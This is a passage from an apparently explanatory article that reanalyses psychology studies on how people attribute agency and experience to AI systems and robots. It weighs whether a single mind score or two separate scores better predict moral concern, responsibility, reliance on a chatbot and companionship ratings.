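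These estimates are imprecise because they rest on only 13 characters. The correlation of 0.82 could plausibly be anywhere from 0.49 to 0.94, and the correlation of 0.22 anywhere from −0.38 to 0.69. A meaningless second predictor would add about four percentage points by chance, well below 17 or 18, but one unusual character such as God could have a large effect. The article may also contain a misprint. Gray and her co-authors report a z of 2.10 for the difference between the two harm correlations and 2.86 for the difference between the two punishment correlations, where a z above 1.96 counts as statistically significant. The test that reproduces the first figure gives only about 1.97 for the second.

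The other four judgments, such as liking a character or wanting to save it, correlated with both factors at between 0.38 and 0.72, so a single score would lose little in predicting them. The authors suggest that mind had seemed to be one thing because people use both dimensions in these judgments. That may be right, but the mind ratings alone are enough to give that impression, since they correlated at about 0.87 with one another even though none of them asked how much a character was worth.

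### Moral judgments of machines

Gray and her co-authors linked agency to being a moral agent, who can do right or wrong, and experience to being a moral patient, whom others can treat rightly or wrongly. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* tests both links for machines. Participants rated each entity's agency and experience, how wrong it would be for the entity to harm a person, and how much it would deserve to be held responsible for a bad outcome. Below, "moral responsibility" means the average of the last two ratings, and "moral concern" means the average of two others, how wrong it would be to harm the entity and how much moral concern it deserves.

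The researchers predicted each moral judgment from agency and experience together. The next table shows how many points the judgment rises, on a scale from 0 to 100, for each extra point of agency or experience.

| Judgment | Entities | Agency | Experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral responsibility | AI systems, analysed alone | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| Moral responsibility | AI systems, analysed with the others | 0.36 | 0.10 |
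| Moral responsibility | Humans, animals, objects and others | 0.42 | −0.01 |
| Moral concern | AI systems, analysed alone | 0.20 | 0.43 |
| Moral concern | AI systems, analysed with the others | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| Moral concern | Humans, animals, objects and others | 0.13 | 0.43 |

For AI systems analysed alone, experience predicted moral concern more than twice as strongly as agency did, while both predicted moral responsibility about equally. The result for responsibility is fragile, because in the exploratory model that included all 26 entities, agency predicted the responsibility of AI systems more than three times as strongly as experience did. For the other entities, experience did not predict responsibility once the model accounted for agency, as the link between agency and moral agents would suggest.

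The coefficients for moral concern also overstate how much experience matters in comparisons between machines, because people rated all the machines low on it. The lowest-rated and highest-rated machines differ by about 12 points on experience and about 18 on agency. Multiplied by the coefficients, 0.43 for experience and 0.20 for agency, those ranges correspond to 5.2 and 3.5 points of moral concern.

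All the coefficients for AI systems are positive, so a single score should do reasonably well. Ratings of agency and experience together explained only 18% of the variance in moral concern and 11% of the variance in responsibility. If the two ratings varied equally and correlated at 0.5, their total would explain about 96% as much of the variance in moral concern, or about 17%. Most of the disagreement about how to treat a machine, or how much to blame it, therefore has little to do with how much mind people see in it, whether that is measured on one dimension or two.

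### Relying on a chatbot's answers

A more practical decision for a chatbot's user is whether to believe what it says. In their second study, Chen and colleagues asked 604 people eight factual questions, each with two possible answers, such as whether food takes 7 or 30 seconds to reach the stomach. Each question came with a reply from Theta, the fictitious chatbot. Half of Theta's replies were correct, and half contradicted themselves. The researchers counted people as relying on Theta when their final answer matched Theta's, which happened about 75% of the time.

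People who attributed more cognitive capacities to language models, such as reasoning and remembering, agreed with Theta more often (β = 0.163, p = 0.010). For each extra point on the seven-point scale, the odds of agreeing were about 1.18 times as high, which would raise a 75% chance of agreeing to about 78%. The researchers found no evidence that emotional attributions predicted agreement (p = 0.224), even when they tested them before adding cognitive attributions to the analysis.

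Averaging all ten capacities would mix a useful predictor with one that may be useless, so the result supports separating some mental capacities from others. But the two groups in this study don't quite match agency and experience. The five "emotional" capacities included no feelings, and one of them, having thoughts, resembles a capacity that belonged to Agency in the 2007 survey. The study therefore doesn't show whether a user's belief that a chatbot feels pain or joy would affect reliance.

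The correlation may not reflect an effect of beliefs on reliance either. About half of the participants rated language models after answering the questions, so their experience with Theta could have changed their ratings. People also sometimes agree with a chatbot because they already thought the same thing. The experiment with videos about companions, tools and machines was a better test, but the videos made no reliable difference to overall agreement. This is only weak evidence against an effect, because a video that raised cognitive ratings by half a point should raise agreement by only about 1.5 percentage points, and the margin of error for each group was about five points.

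The trust results are clearer evidence that people who attribute more mind to a machine don't necessarily trust it more. In the first study, people who watched the companion video attributed more mental capacities to language models than those who watched the tool video, but trusted the models' outputs less (4.31 versus 4.77 on a 1-to-7 scale).

### Saying that a robot has a mind

Researchers can also ask people directly whether a machine has a mind and see which capacities are associated with the answer. *It feels, therefore it is* (Koban and Banks, 2023) reanalysed six studies in which 967 people watched or met a humanoid robot called Ray. A hidden person controlled Ray, using a fixed set of responses. Participants rated Ray on three groups of capacities, 20 in all, taken from Malle's research, and then answered yes or no when asked whether it had a mind. Overall, 53% said yes.

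| Group of capacities | Odds of saying "yes" multiply by | Chance of "yes", starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Affective, such as feeling happy | 1.76 | 64% |
| Reality interaction, such as moving on its own | 1.40 | 58% |
| Social and moral, such as telling right from wrong | 1.08 (not significant) | 52% |

The table shows how the answer differs when a person's rating for one group is a point higher on the seven-point scale and the other two ratings stay the same. Affective ratings predicted the answer in five of the six studies. They were the lowest of the three on average in every study, so people mostly doubted that Ray could feel. But those who thought it could were the most likely to say it had a mind.

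If all the capacities measured one underlying quantity equally well, they should predict the answer about equally. The reality-interaction ratings came from only four questions and were less reliable, which may have weakened their effect. That can't explain the result for social and moral capacities, because Koban and Banks measured them with as many questions as the affective capacities and almost as reliably.

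An equally weighted mind score would therefore be an imperfect measure of what people mean when they say a robot has a mind, because it gives too much weight to moral capacities and too little to feeling. However, the direction of influence is uncertain. Koban and Banks point out that people may quickly decide a robot has a mind and then justify that decision by rating its feelings higher.

### Choosing a companion

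Banks and Li asked participants to talk with a Replika companion and then rate its potential for eudaimonic exchange (feeling inspired, fulfilled or improved by the relationship) and connective coordination (feeling in step with a companion that is present and caring). They found that prior belief in AI's agency was associated with higher ratings for eudaimonic exchange, while prior belief in its experience was associated with higher ratings for connective coordination.

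To decide between one mind score and two, we have to predict companionship from the mind ratings. Banks and Li did the reverse, so their result supports two scores less clearly than it appears to. They used the two companionship ratings to predict each mind rating because the companionship ratings correlated more strongly with each other (0.781) than the mind ratings did (0.475). They describe this choice as a convenience, not a claim about causes.

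The published results allow an estimate of how much each mind rating contributes when both are used to predict companionship. Eudaimonic exchange correlated at about 0.56 with agency and 0.66 with experience, while connective coordination correlated at about 0.44 and 0.73. When both ratings predict eudaimonic exchange together, the estimated standardized weights are about 0.5 for experience and 0.3 for agency. For connective coordination, they are about 0.7 and 0.1. Experience is thus the stronger predictor of both kinds of companionship, and agency improves the prediction mainly for eudaimonic exchange.

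The next table compares a single score with two separate scores for these judgments and the ones from 2007.

| Judgment | Variance explained by one score | Variance explained by two scores |
|---|---|---|
| Deserving punishment (13 characters) | 54% | 72% |
| Painful to harm (13 characters) | 62% | 79% |
| Eudaimonic exchange (about 38 people) | 50% | 52% |
| Connective coordination (about 38 people) | 46% | 54% |

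With 38 people, a meaningless second predictor would add one or two percentage points, so the gain for eudaimonic exchange could easily be chance. The gain for connective coordination is larger, but it comes from a small sample and an unplanned analysis. The experimental part of the study can't settle the question, because the description of the companion as having a mind mentioned both thinking and feeling.

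### One score for Jennie and Cicero

Jennie, the robot puppy, and Cicero, the Diplomacy player, have similar averages of agency and experience but nearly opposite profiles, which a single mind score would hide. With separate scores, the coefficients for moral concern predict a rating of 28.8 for Jennie and 28.3 for Cicero. The prediction for Cicero uses the earlier estimate of 7.5 for experience, because the article's text doesn't give the exact rating. If agency and experience had equal weight, as in a single score, the prediction for Cicero would be about 2.6 points higher than Jennie's. Jennie actually received the most moral concern of any AI system, at 35.92, and the difference from Cicero was of medium size. The single score therefore puts the two in the wrong order, but the separate scores predict nearly a tie and also miss most of the difference.

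Two scores do no better for moral responsibility. They predict 42.0 for Jennie and about 44.5 for Cicero, but Cicero's rating was higher than those of only two other systems, Roomba and AlphaZero. The most responsible system was the Tesla Full Self-Driving car, at 54.58. Ladak and colleagues suggest that people consider how much harm a system could do, and that having a physical body may increase moral concern. The four systems with the highest concern ratings, Jennie, Sophia, Spot and the car, all have bodies. (The coefficients also come mostly from differences between people who rated the same system, so they were never likely to predict differences between systems well.)

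What a researcher gains from a single score is mainly reliability. Random errors in the agency and experience ratings partly cancel when the two are added, while what they have in common accumulates. Subtracting one from the other removes what they have in common and leaves the errors. In Banks and Li's ratings of AI in general, agency and experience varied equally, with reliabilities of 0.81 and 0.91. The reliability of their sum is then

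(0.81 + 0.91 + 2 × 0.475) / (2 + 2 × 0.475) = 0.91,

and the reliability of their difference is

(0.81 + 0.91 − 2 × 0.475) / (2 − 2 × 0.475) = 0.73.

A researcher studying why some people see more mind in AI than others do has good reason to prefer the sum, especially with a small sample. Using the sum also requires one statistical test instead of two, which lowers the chance of a false result.

The advantage almost disappears when comparing machines. Nearly 490 people rated each of the 26 entities in 2025, and averaging that many answers removes most of the random error from both agency and experience. A researcher who wants a summary number can report the average of the two scores and the difference between them, which together preserve all the information in the originals. Jennie would then have an average of 19.4 and an agency rating 5 points above its experience rating. For Cicero, the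 gap would be between 23 and 35 points.
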